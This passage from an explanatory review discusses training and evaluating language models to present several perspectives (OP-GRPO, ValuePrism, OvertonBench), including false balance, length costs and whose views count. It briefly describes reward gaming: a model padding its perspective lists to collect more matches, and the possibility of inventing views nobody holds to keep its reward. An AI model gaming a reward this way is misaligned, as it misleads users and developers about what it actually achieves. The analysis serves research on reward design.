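*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) introduces OP-GRPO, which trains a model using the GRPO algorithm with a reward for the number of views in each response. The trained model gives several perspectives without being prompted to.

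The training data come from ValuePrism, a collection of 31,000 situations written by people, with 218,000 machine-written values, rights and duties that bear on them. Fu and colleagues turned these into sentences that each state a perspective, removed duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They first fine-tuned their models on example responses with two parts, a list of perspectives and a summary for the user. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was

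reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

- *Coverage* is the share of the reference perspectives that the response's list matches.
- *Uniqueness* is the number of distinct perspectives in the list divided by its length.
- *Format* is worth up to 0.2 for following the two-part layout.

(In practice, the first two rewards rise in steps up to these maximums.)

A program finds the matches by comparing embeddings. At first, one generated perspective could match several references, because sentences about the same situation share many words. Fu and colleagues therefore mask words that come from the question and accept a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match. They then remove both sentences from the comparison. If the references are A, B and C, and the model lists A, a paraphrase of A, and B, the paraphrase can't also match C. Coverage and uniqueness are both 2/3, and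 the reward is 1.2 plus the format bonus. A 3-billion-weight model trained without this one-to-one matching scored 39.4 on situations with five reference perspectives, compared with 54.6 when trained with it.

The table compares trained models with untrained ones that were explicitly asked for several perspectives. The ValuePrism score is the average probability, in percent, that a classifier assigns to a response implying a reference perspective. The other column shows the score on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

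| Model | ValuePrism | OvertonBench (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, OP-GRPO | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Even the 3-billion-parameter Llama beat GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, on ValuePrism, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than every trained model on OvertonBench. Training more than doubled Llama's ValuePrism score but raised its OvertonBench score by only 0.03. Part of the ValuePrism gain probably comes from learning which perspectives ValuePrism tends to include and how it words them. The OvertonBench gain is better evidence of a general ability, though it depends on a model's judgement.

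The uniqueness reward hardly changed coverage, but it made response length level off during training. Without it, responses kept getting longer as the model padded its list to pick up more matches. When uniqueness counted as much as coverage, however, the score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward has no term for validity. If a model adds a distinct perspective that nobody holds, its coverage stays the same and its uniqueness remains perfect, so it earns the same reward. Penalizing perspectives that aren't on the reference list would fix this, but it would also penalize reasonable views that the list omits.

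### False balance

Giving every view equal credit works better for disputes over values than for questions of fact. Suppose OvertonBench included the question of whether the Earth is flat, and a tenth of participants believed that it is. An accurate response would mention the belief and explain why it is wrong. The believers would probably not feel "mostly represented", so the response would lose credit. The easiest way to raise its score would be to present a flat Earth as a serious possibility.

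Weighting views by support only reduces this problem, because the number of people who hold a view doesn't show whether it is true. The flat-Earth group would count for 10% of the score instead of a third or a half, but a response would still score higher by pleasing it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions that factual recall can't settle. This works for a benchmark, but an assistant can't choose the questions it gets, and many of them combine facts with values.

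Wagner and Abend's model answer on the flat Earth reports that most people believe the Earth is round, that science supports them, and that a minority disagrees. It includes the minority view as a fact about public opinion, but bases its own claim about the Earth's shape on the evidence. A response to the street question could likewise report the measured effect on air pollution as a finding and the three positions as views that people hold. A resident who denies the effect would find their preferred policy in the response but not their factual claim.

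A model can also make the opposite mistake and give only one answer when recognised authorities disagree. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, an open database, and tested whether four models acknowledged the dispute. None did so reliably, and letting them reason first made them worse on balance. A rule that models should give one answer to factual questions and several to questions of value would therefore be too simple.

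### The cost in length

Each extra view makes a response longer. If a fair account of one position needs 60 words, six need 360, and a reader who wanted a quick answer may not reach the sixth. Shortening each account can reduce a position to a slogan that its supporters don't recognise as their own. OvertonBench would then count the view as missing even though the response mentions it.

Some of the usual length is padding. Fu and colleagues found that their trained models covered more of the ValuePrism perspectives than prompted models did, in considerably shorter responses. Weighted coverage gives a developer a reason to leave out the rarest views when space is short. In the street example, dropping C would save a third of the space and lower weighted coverage from 1 to 0.8. But it would remove the view of one resident in five, and the resident who asked may hold that view. A response could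 instead state each of the three positions in one sentence and offer to explain any of them, which would rely on the model's ability to represent a particular view when asked.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Every coverage score depends on who supplied the list of views and who judged whether a response contains them.

| Test | Source of the views | Judge of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | about 60 Americans per question | the same people |
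| PluralEval | Reddit commenters | a language model |
| ValuePrism test | a language model, with human review | a classifier |

None of these sources tests whether a view is reasonable in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, which requires either suggestive evidence or support from a significant part of the population. OvertonBench counts any group that the clustering algorithm finds, even one of three people. Mundada and colleagues use data from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. They accept that their results are specific to that platform, but say others can use the method with different data.

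Fu and colleagues call ValuePrism's perspectives "human", although a GPT model wrote them and people only reviewed them. The reviewers came from varied backgrounds, but it was easier for them to reject a bad perspective than to notice a missing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. A model trained to cover such a list learns another model's account of what people disagree about, and it can score perfectly while leaving out a view that neither model would generate.

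Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording who proposed each view, who considered it defensible and who objected, instead of reducing this to a single list. They also recommend searching for views that models rarely produce, since even a diverse panel can only approve positions it is shown. Groups might disagree about which views are defensible. For example, car owners might consider a proposal to remove all parking unreasonable, while people without cars consider it ordinary. A benchmark could then show which positions everyone accepts and which only some people accept, and a response could include this information.

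Nobody seems to have built such a benchmark. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed the literature up to October 2026 and found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism. All four used a single undivided population, and none compared the range of reasonable views between countries or social groups. An OvertonBench score is therefore evidence of how well a response represents opinion in the United States. A response that covers every view held there could still omit one that is common elsewhere.
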